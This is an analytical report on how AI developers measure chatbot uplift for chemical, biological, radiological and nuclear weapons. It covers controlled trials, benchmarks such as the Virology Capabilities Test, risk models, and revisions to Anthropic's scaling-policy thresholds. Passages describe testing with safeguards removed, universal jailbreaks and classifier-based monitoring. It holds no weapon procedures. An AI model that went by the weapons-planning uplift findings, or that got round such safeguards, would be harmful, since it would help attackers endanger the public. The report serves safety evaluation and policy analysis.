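An uplift trial resembles a drug trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group that has the AI model or a control group that doesn't, give everyone the same task, and compare how well the groups do. If participants could choose their group, the most motivated might all choose the model, and their motivation would explain some of their success. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but with only eight or ten people in each, one unusually able person can still shift the result.

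Most trials recruit novices because the participants stand in for the people in the threat model. Definitions of a novice vary. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, accepted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, wanted most of their participants to have passed a college-level course in the relevant science but excluded anyone with a degree in it. Neither group is much like a terrorist, because paid volunteers stop when the study ends and a determined attacker might keep trying for years.

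The control group normally has the internet without AI. This is getting harder to arrange because search engines now put AI summaries above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and the network, yet four of the 76 people in their control group admitted to using such tools occasionally. The group with AI often gets a version of the model with some or all of its safeguards switched off. Otherwise, that group might do poorly only because the model refused to answer.

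Graders then score the participants' work. Graders who expect chatbots to help may give higher scores to people who had one, so in a well-run trial they don't know which group produced each piece of work.

Researchers should decide which measure matters most, and how large a difference would count, before they see any results. They usually look for a statistically significant difference, which means one so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. If they check 20 independent measures and the model has no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Researchers who choose the measure after seeing the results can therefore often find uplift where there is none, or choose a measure that doesn't show uplift when there is some.

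Researchers testing a drug start by assuming that it doesn't work and need data to show otherwise. Using this convention in an uplift trial has a drawback for safety, because researchers start by assuming that the model gives no help, and small trials often miss real effects. A cautious developer would ask whether the trial rules out a worrying amount of help, which is much harder to show.

### Planning trials

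RAND ran one of the earliest controlled studies in 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how teams planned a hypothetical attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. Experts then judged whether the plans were workable. There were only 15 teams, and Gupta and colleagues report a p-value of 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference between the two groups at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time.

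OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and published the results as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI gave them a research version of the model that refused less. Access to the model raised the accuracy of answers on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies were reasonable evidence about the chatbots of 2023 but could show little about later ones.

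Anthropic got a clearer result in 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans.

| Group | Average score | Multiple of the control group's score |
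|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic judged that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that uplift of five times or more would add significantly to it. Claude Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, which Anthropic thought was too close to the lower threshold to rule out danger, and it released the model with stronger safeguards.

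That caution was sensible, because the groups were too small to distinguish an uplift of 2.5 times from one of 2.8 times. Anthropic put a margin of 13 percentage points on the averages of both the control group and the Claude Opus 4 group. If the control group's true average was 21% instead of 25%, which is well within that margin, the uplift was three times and the model was above the threshold.

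The upper line is stranger, because it may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that five times a control score of 25% is 125%. If 100% is the highest possible score, no model could have reached the line in this trial. Anthropic's alternative test, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, was also out of reach if that means 80 percentage points. Ho and Berg also could not find out where the lines came from or how the scoring worked. Some of that secrecy is justified, because a detailed marking scheme for weapons plans could help people trying to make weapons, but Anthropic could presumably have published the maximum score without helping them.

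A multiple also depends heavily on the control group's score. If the internet users had scored 12%, the AI-assisted plans' same score of 63% would have been more than five times as high and would have crossed the upper line.

Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, which is enough to make a plan fail. This is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but less so about later ones, because a plan with one critical failure is closer to working than a plan with several. Anthropic later wrote that plans made with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than the control group's.

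Few companies were running such trials in mid-2025. *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's July comparison of seven developers, listed a trial only for Anthropic. It seems to cover only recent models, since OpenAI had run its GPT-4 study the year before and Meta had tested Llama 3.

Anthropic has since run planning trials with experts. In one, PhD-level biologists scored 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In another, reported in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, experts with AI averaged 0.64 and those without it averaged 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

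The second ratio is about 1.7, smaller than the novices' 2.53 with a much older model. The tasks and scoring were different and experts start from a higher baseline, so the two ratios don't show that experts gain less from AI. In OpenAI's study, which gave both groups the same tests, the experts' accuracy rose more than the students'. Experts can notice when a chatbot is wrong, and they know what to ask next.

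### A trial in a working laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people carry out tasks, not just plan them. They ran an eight-week trial in summer 2025 with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped pay for the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

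Participants worked alone on five ordinary laboratory biology tasks that together represented part of a more worrying project. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and gave no technical training except in safety. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous material. Two coordinators collected both groups' samples and shuffled them so that the assessors could not tell whose work they were judging. Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main measure, which was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks.

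| Measure | With chatbots | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the single task with the clearest difference | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Estimated effect on a typical task, pooling the results | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The chatbot group did slightly worse on the main measure, but the uncertainty interval is so wide that the result is compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Only nine people finished the sequence, and the chatbot group would have been ahead if two more of its members had finished.

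The trial was too small because the work was harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them, while specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers therefore combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that chatbots make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with about an 86% chance that the true effect is positive. This analysis deserves less weight than the main one, because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished. But other evidence also suggests that chatbots helped. The chatbot group had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked within the tasks. On the task in the middle row of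 the table, the chatbot group succeeded about six days sooner.

The results suggest that the chatbots of mid-2025 gave novices a little practical help and probably multiplied their success on a typical task by no more than about 2.6. Hong and colleagues warned against treating this as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using chatbots, and two in five of those with access to them never showed one a picture of their work. Developers have also released much stronger models since. However, the trial supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and it simplified some of the work, so succeeding in it would not have shown that someone could carry out a whole project alone.

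An earlier and much smaller trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared people who had the internet with people who also had ChatGPT. The group with ChatGPT seemed to do somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial had at most ten participants, too few to support firm conclusions.

### What the trials show about tacit knowledge

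The Active Site trial offers some support for the view that tacit knowledge protects society from AI-assisted amateurs. Models that outscored specialists on written tests made little measurable difference in the lab. Participants with and without chatbots both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, presumably because a video can show a skilled person's hand movements. Heavier chatbot users did no better than lighter users on the one task where the researchers could check. Between the second and eighth weeks, chatbot users became somewhat less confident in the tools, while participants without them became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

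However, 55% of the control group managed one task using only the internet, although the researchers had expected novices to find it difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a similar surprise in a 2024 pilot with eight people. Those with Claude did no better than the others, but everyone did well. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many had suggested, while noting that the tasks were fairly basic.

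These results show that a trial can find no uplift either because most of the control group succeed without AI or because almost nobody succeeds in either group. If 90% of the control group succeed, a model can raise the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. If almost nobody succeeds in either group, a trial of ordinary size cannot detect a difference. Anthropic's pilot had the first problem and the core sequence at Active Site had the second. A finding of "no uplift" is also not very reassuring when the control group does well, since it means that novices could already do the work without AI.

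Ho and Berg distinguished physical skill, which people acquire by practising, from other know-how that experts rarely write down, such as what to check when an experiment goes wrong. A chatbot can plausibly supply that other know-how in words. They thought sceptics had somewhat overstated the importance of physical skill, because virologists do not seem to consider it a much greater obstacle than others, but they accepted that only laboratory trials could answer the objection.

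Some researchers think the existing trials understate the danger. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a December 2025 RAND paper by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, which concluded that current models could successfully guide users through relevant technical processes. The 2026 paper adds that if such findings hold, its own estimates of the severity of biological terrorism may be too low. Good guidance is necessary but not sufficient for uplift, because a novice still has to follow it. At Active Site, participants often struggled to get accurate answers to their particular problems, even from models that do very well on tests.

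None of the trials addresses the related objection that attackers would need facilities and materials. Planning trials involve no physical work, and Active Site provided the facilities and materials for its trial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that it remains hard to assess how much material barriers still limit people.

### Four kinds of weapon and one fixed rule

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, published the largest planning study in July 2026. They were mainly interested in the method, because earlier studies had defined novices, tasks and success differently and nobody could compare the results. They therefore wrote a set of Threshold Exceedance Criteria, which specify who may take part, which weapons and stages of a plan to cover, and what counts as "material uplift".

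The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, ended up with 527, and divided them among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Each scenario had three groups. One wrote a plan without the model, a second wrote one with it, and a third wrote one without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. This let the researchers measure whether the model helped people create a plan and whether it helped them improve one. At least two technical experts and two experts on terrorist operations scored each plan, without knowing whether its writer had used the model.

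An improvement on any one measure counted as material uplift only if, in both comparisons, it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, a rise from 20 to 28 would not count even if the researchers were certain it was real. They adjusted for the number of measures with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by that number. With 20 measures, the threshold for each would be 0.25%.

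Only the radiological scenario met the rule. In the chemical scenario, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans but not the science, and the gain fell short of the threshold. The researchers found no material uplift in the biological and nuclear scenarios. In at least one scenario, the model had significant but opposite effects on new and existing plans, so a study that measured only one kind of plan would have been misleading.

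In the chemical scenario, the experts also judged the model's instruction to be as good as an expert's or better for 69% of the plans they assessed, but there was no material uplift. A developer who had looked only at the model's answers would have found the result alarming. Apparently, either people can find much of the same information with a search engine, or they fail to use the model's better answers.

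The rule is strict, which mostly guards against false alarms. The radiological result is therefore fairly convincing, but the other three results are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because a real but moderate effect could easily fail one of the tests. Experts also had to estimate how likely the plans were to work, because carrying them out would have been unethical.

Amazon responded by adding training data aimed at the radiological problem and updating the filter that checks the model's conversations. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the criteria. This is good evidence that the safeguards worked on ordinary participants, but it does not show what someone who bypassed them could get from the model, which is why Anthropic tests with the safeguards removed.

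The result also raises some doubt about Anthropic's decision to leave radiological weapons out of its analysis. The decision may still be right, because a better plan does not give anyone the materials. But a company that runs trials only in biology would have missed the uplift that Amazon's researchers found.

### What benchmarks add

Trials are slow. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February, when developers already had newer models. Developers therefore rely heavily on benchmarks, which are sets of questions that a computer can mark in hours. Ho and Berg estimated in June 2025 that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks also allow outsiders to compare models from different companies.

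The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has been the most informative public test. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it has 322 questions based on laboratory situations, written by virologists with doctoral training. Many include images, and the writers tried to choose problems whose answers are not on the internet. In the hardest version, the model gets a mark only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025.

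The test covers unwritten know-how, so it partly addresses sceptics' objection that models only repeat published facts. But it can't show whether a novice would describe a problem accurately enough to get the right answer from a model. People who write benchmark questions know the technical terms and which details matter, whereas a novice may not.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had novices answer benchmark questions with and without chatbots. Those with chatbots were about 4.2 times as accurate (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But they did worse than the chatbots alone, sometimes failing to get or accept correct answers that the chatbots could give.

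Google DeepMind says in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that it would typically use such tests to argue that a model lacks the abilities needed for misuse and so needs no safeguards. Developers can't make that argument once every new model passes. Anthropic had used the virologists' score of 22.1% as its threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already exceeded it, so when Claude Opus 4 scored higher still, Anthropic called the test saturated.

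A saturated test stops informing decisions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a model able to give dangerous help would pass a test 99% of the time. When the test is new, a model with only textbook knowledge passes 10% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by about ten. A few years later, models that cannot give dangerous help pass 90% of the time. A pass now raises the odds by only a tenth, so the developer learns almost nothing from the test.

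"Saturated" has two meanings here. Ho and Berg listed the Virology Capabilities Test as the only common benchmark that was not saturated, because models were still far from a perfect score. Anthropic meant that models had scored above the level that would have been reassuring. Both statements were true. Evaluators can still use a test like this to compare models, even when the scores can no longer show that a model is safe.

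Developers can write harder questions, but these eventually run into the same problem, and a score above those of the best experts is hard to interpret. Outsiders also have difficulty judging the private tests. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2025 review that checked companies' model reports against a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests and found that none fully met it.

### From a score to an estimate of risk

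Benchmark scores and uplift ratios do not measure risk by themselves. Suppose people attempt a particular kind of attack once every five years on average, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is then 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years. If a model multiplies the chance of success by 2.5, the expected rate rises to one every 200 years.

The calculation assumes that a gain in planning carries over fully into practice, but it may not. Suppose the original 1% came from a 20% chance of writing a sound plan and a 5% chance of carrying it out, and the model raises the first figure to 50%. If the additional 30% who need the model to write a plan are also worse at carrying it out, and succeed only 1% of the time, the total is 20% × 5% + 30% × 1% = 1.3%.

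| Assumption | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Average time between successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, or no gain in practice | 0.2 | 1% | 500 years |
| The newly able planners are worse at execution | 0.2 | 1.3% | 385 years |
| The whole gain carries over | 0.2 | 2.5% | 200 years |
| The whole gain carries over and more people try | 0.4 | 2.5% | 100 years |

A ratio of scores can also understate the change in the chance of success. Suppose a project has four parts, all of which must be right, and a person's score is their chance of getting each part right. Someone who scores 25% gets all four right about 0.4% of the time, and someone who scores 63% does so about 16% of the time. The second score is about 2.5 times the first, but the chance of success is about 40 times as high. But if both people share a blind spot that ruins every plan, neither ever succeeds. Anthropic acknowledged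 that it did not know how uplift in its tests translates into the real world and relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

The most detailed public attempt at the conversion comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considered only individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. His model combines six quantities:

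- the number of people with a given level of training
- the share of them who could do the technical work
- the share of those who could also manage the rest of an attack without being stopped
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Multiplying the first five gives a yearly probability for each level of training, and adding these gives the total. Righetti then asked what would follow from two hypothetical test results. In the first, a trial finds that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the technical work. In the second, an expert panel finds that AI can help produce satisfactory plans. Six specialists and five forecasters with excellent records reviewed his reasoning and gave their own figures. The table shows the central estimates, with 90% ranges in brackets, before accounting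 for any safeguards.

| Estimate | Without these AI abilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

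The ranges overlap so much that the top of Righetti's first range is higher than his central estimate with AI. This overlap does not mean that AI might make no difference, because much of the uncertainty is about how many people would ever try. That uncertainty affects both columns, so the relative increase is probably less uncertain than either level. Righetti's central estimate rises about sevenfold and the reviewers' about sixfold. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so their agreement with him is weaker support than it seems.

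Changing one quantity at a time has a limited effect in the model. If the share of graduates who could do the technical work rose to 10% and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If only their willingness to try rose, to one in a million a year, expected deaths would stay below 33,000 a year. If both rose, the figure would exceed 100,000. An uplift trial measures the change in technical ability but cannot measure the change in willingness.

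DHS had the same difficulty in 2006, when it asked experts to put numbers on what terrorists would choose. Righetti says the rate at which people turn to violence is one of the weakest parts of his evidence. But his model is far simpler than the DHS event tree. He also published it with a calculator, so readers who disagree with a number can change it and see how the result changes.

His first hypothetical result was a ten-percentage-point increase in completion with chatbots, but in the Active Site trial, of which he was also a senior author, completion of the core sequence was slightly lower with them. The task with the clearest difference did show a gap of more than 13 points, but completing one step does not mean completing the whole sequence. The trial also gives a reason to be careful with expert forecasts, because specialists and forecasters had expected chatbots to more than double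 the completion rate.

Experts also disagree about what a benchmark score implies. Williams and colleagues (2025), of the Forecasting Research Institute, asked biologists and forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe, and then the risk if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The biologists' median estimate rose fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, while the forecasters' nearly doubled, from 0.38% to 0.7%.

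Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, wanted to use estimates like these to set a minimum standard for all companies. They calculate risk from the same three factors as the DHS risk equation, once with AI and once without, and take the difference. They then multiply the difference by a figure for how the company releases the model. This figure is 1 for ordinary public access, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 for freely downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards. If a model would add 10 units of harm through a public service and the figure for downloadable weights is 3, releasing the weights would add 30. The researchers worked out illustrative figures for cyberattacks but concluded that the evidence on biological risk was too thin to support a numerical minimum.

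Other assessments describe risk in categories. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sorts biological AI into risk tiers by its capability, who can access it and how bad the consequences could be, and presents the tiers as a rough guide, not a validated score. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered its test results together with its safeguards and described the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In Righetti's model, a yearly chance of 0.15% means thousands of expected deaths, so two readers could agree with Anthropic's description and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

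## Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other AI company had rules of this kind. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, and at least five of the revisions affected chemical and biological weapons. Some clarified the rules, and some made them easier to meet.

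### The first thresholds

The 2023 policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. ASL-2 applied to models at the time. ASL-3 was for more capable models, such as one whose knowledge of biology could help someone make a dangerous weapon. Anthropic committed to pausing if a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew more about what such models could do.

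The early policy also had a safety margin. Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. Effective compute is a measure of training that counts both computing power and better methods. In October 2024 Anthropic conceded that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to provide this margin. It also said that its techniques could not predict such distances with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). Version 2.0, which took effect that month, replaced the figure with a requirement that Anthropic make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

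Version 2.0 also defined the main weapons threshold, which a model would reach if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to obtain, produce or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic assumed that attackers would have funding and up to a year to work, but no specialist knowledge at the start. It compared what they could do with the model to a fixed baseline of what they could do with the online resources available in 2023.

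In March 2025, version 2.1 added a higher threshold, covering models that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Anthropic had not yet worked out the safeguards beyond ASL-3 that such a model would need. Version 2.2 followed on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the list of people whom ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model. The list already excluded highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and version 2.2 also excluded other sophisticated insiders.

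The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reason for relaxing the security standard. Anthropic was mostly worried about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on many different questions, than through theft. That is a reasonable argument about amateurs, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it, in the same month that it released its first model with ASL-3 protections.

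### Stronger protections for Claude Opus 4

That model was Claude Opus 4. Its uplift in the planning trial was 2.53 times, below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk. But the rules in force since 2024 required Anthropic to show that the model was far enough from the threshold, and the result was too close to show that. Anthropic described its decision to use stronger safeguards as precautionary. Better test scores meant that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons.

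A break-even calculation, like those DHS uses when it cannot estimate the chance of an attack, supports this. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards would do 10 units of harm to Anthropic and its users, and that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 200 units of expected harm. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. A trial with eight to ten people per group could hardly have shown that the chance was below 5%.

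Anthropic had outlined the protections in October 2024. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, check users' requests and the model's answers as they appear and can block them. Afterwards, an inexpensive model scans conversations for problems and a stronger one examines anything suspicious. When staff or outside testers find a new jailbreak, Anthropic retrains the classifiers to recognise it. Anthropic can exempt users it has vetted, such as safety testers. It planned to protect the model's weights by granting access only for a limited time and with another employee's approval.

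At the time, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection. The decision to protect Claude Opus 4 followed from that commitment, but it was fairly easy because Anthropic had already planned the protections and later judged their cost reasonable. Taking precautions on ambiguous evidence would be much harder if it meant cancelling a release, or if nobody knew how to build the safeguards.

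### From safety levels to risk reports

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced most of this structure. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had found the thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected, a situation it called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived before the trial ended.

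The ambiguity weakened one of the policy's original purposes. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act too. A company that says "we cannot rule it out" gives them much less reason to act than one that can show a model is dangerous. Anthropic also thought that the American government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and economic growth. Some of the safeguards for later levels also looked impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights, and its report called the highest, which is meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

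Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, add a reason based on incentives. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive measures or even a pause, so a company would be tempted to decide that the model had not crossed it.

Anthropic therefore split the policy into two parts: what it will do regardless of its competitors, and what it believes every leading developer should do. It no longer promises to follow the second part if other developers do not. It also removed language that readers had taken to mean it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low.

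Williams and Freund were at first critical of this. They thought a pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and did not expect a report admitting high risk to have the same effect. They became more positive on closer reading, partly because the old promise had been weaker than it looked. Since version 2.0, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep, but worried that other developers would weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

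The rewrite made little practical difference for known weapons, since Anthropic still promises to maintain ASL-3 protections or better whatever its competitors do. It matters more for the most capable models. The 2025 policy required safeguards beyond ASL-3 once a model could substantially help a state programme. Anthropic now promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3 at its highest weapons threshold, applied to more kinds of use. It includes security designed to stop theft by states only in its recommendations to the industry.

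In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers all the company's public models and some internal ones, while a system card describes the tests and safeguards for one model. In the report, Anthropic judges how much risk remains after the safeguards and has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. This assessment is closer to what DHS means by risk than a capability threshold is.

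The August 2026 report raised an earlier rating from very low to low after Anthropic found a gap in its safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic could not have detected the problem with a capability threshold, because the models were no more capable than before.

The reports' main weakness is that Anthropic assesses itself. Its chief executive and a designated officer approve each report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, must also agree if Anthropic's case relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too. Outside review is compulsory only when a report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, so a model could cross the highest weapons threshold without an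 outside review. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request a review, but it did not request one for the August report. Zvi, who was initially sceptical of the reports but found this one informative and often candid, thought the trust should request a review next time.

### What CB-1 and CB-2 cover

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. This version has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. The labels CB-1 and CB-2 come from Anthropic's risk reports and system cards, and the policy does not use them.

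| | CB-1 (known weapons) | CB-2 (novel weapons) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might use the model | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities |
| What the model can do | Significantly help them create or obtain a weapon and use it | Replace the scarce expert whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
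| Possible harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| What Anthropic promises | ASL-3 protections or better | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat |
| What it recommends to all developers | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states |

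Footnotes in Anthropic's policy make the definition of CB-2 more precise. They define the scarce experts as world-leading specialists, of whom there might be hundreds. When the policy refers to experts a team would "otherwise" need, it means in a world where the best available AI is that of 2023, a fixed baseline like the one in version 2.0. The current definition of CB-1 has no such date, so Anthropic has more freedom to choose what it compares a model with.

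A novice under CB-1 may have a science degree and is better prepared than most of the public. The team in CB-2 already has good scientists and lacks only the rarest skills. Neither definition directly covers a skilled team that wants to make a known weapon. This gap matters little for the classifiers, which can block a request regardless of who sends it, but it matters more for theft. A state-backed team is better able to steal a model than an amateur is, and Anthropic recommends strong protection against such teams only at CB-2.

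### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

The current wording of CB-2 dates from version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026. In version 3.0, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors create or obtain novel weapons and use them. Now it must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic explained only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". The new definition describes scarce expertise as the main barrier to novel weapons, so Anthropic wants to know when a model removes it.

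There is a good case for the change. Almost any useful scientific tool gives a team of trained researchers significant help, and a developer cannot use a threshold that every strong model crosses to decide which models need extra protection. The new wording also suggests asking whether a team with the model does as well as a team with the specialist, which is a more definite question than whether some amount of help is significant.

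In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi said the revision weakened the policy. Under the new wording, a model no longer counts if it helps in ways other than replacing a specialist, however much it helps. For example, it might save an able team years of work without replacing anyone. Suppose a team has a 1% chance of success on its own and a 10% chance with a leading specialist, and a model raises the 1% to 6%. If 100 such teams tried, the expected number of successes would rise from one to six. The model would still be a poor substitute for the specialist, so it might not reach CB-2.

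Zvi also described the new threshold as strictly harder to reach, which is not quite right. Anthropic raised the amount of help a model must provide, but it also lowered the amount of harm the weapon must be able to cause. The old definition concerned weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the current one includes weapons with comparable consequences. A model that could replace a specialist on a weapon about as damaging as COVID-19 might therefore reach the new threshold without having reached the old one.

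The first of these changes probably had more effect. The Next Web reported that, according to the August risk report, Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the revised threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have found it much harder to explain why such models had not reached a threshold for significant help. It could have argued that the help did not extend to weapons far worse than COVID-19, but that is a narrower defence.

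The timing adds to the suspicion, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 appeared two days after the new wording took effect. Zvi complained that the card called the change a clarification, although the policy itself called it a revision. Anthropic did not fully reassess Opus 4.8 because it judged that the model did not advance beyond its most capable one, Mythos Preview. That is reasonable if the threshold has stayed the same, but Anthropic had assessed Mythos Preview against the old wording. Opus 4.8 had also done better than Mythos Preview on two of the chemical and biological tests, though Anthropic discounted those results.

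This doesn't prove that Anthropic rewrote CB-2 to avoid crossing it. A company learns most about a threshold when its models are close to it, so even an honest correction will often come when it is also convenient. Zvi accepts that developers must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but he wants much stronger justification when a decision is pending. Anthropic could have removed most of the doubt by judging its next few models against both the old and new definitions, so that readers could see whether the new wording changed any result.

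### Judgments on the Mythos models

In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the equivalent of its CB-1 threshold. By the spring of 2026, it thought that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. *CB Threat Models*, an online guide to that assessment, notes that the model could save even experts a substantial amount of time. Because of the safeguards around the model, Anthropic still rated the catastrophic risk as very low, though not negligible.

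In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that the model met the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. It still introduced protections for both thresholds. In August, for instance, Anthropic was still redirecting dual-use biology requests from Fable 5 to a less capable model. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again assumed CB-1 abilities but not CB-2. It judged the risk to be no greater than with Mythos 5 and applied the same ASL-3 protections as for Opus 4.8.

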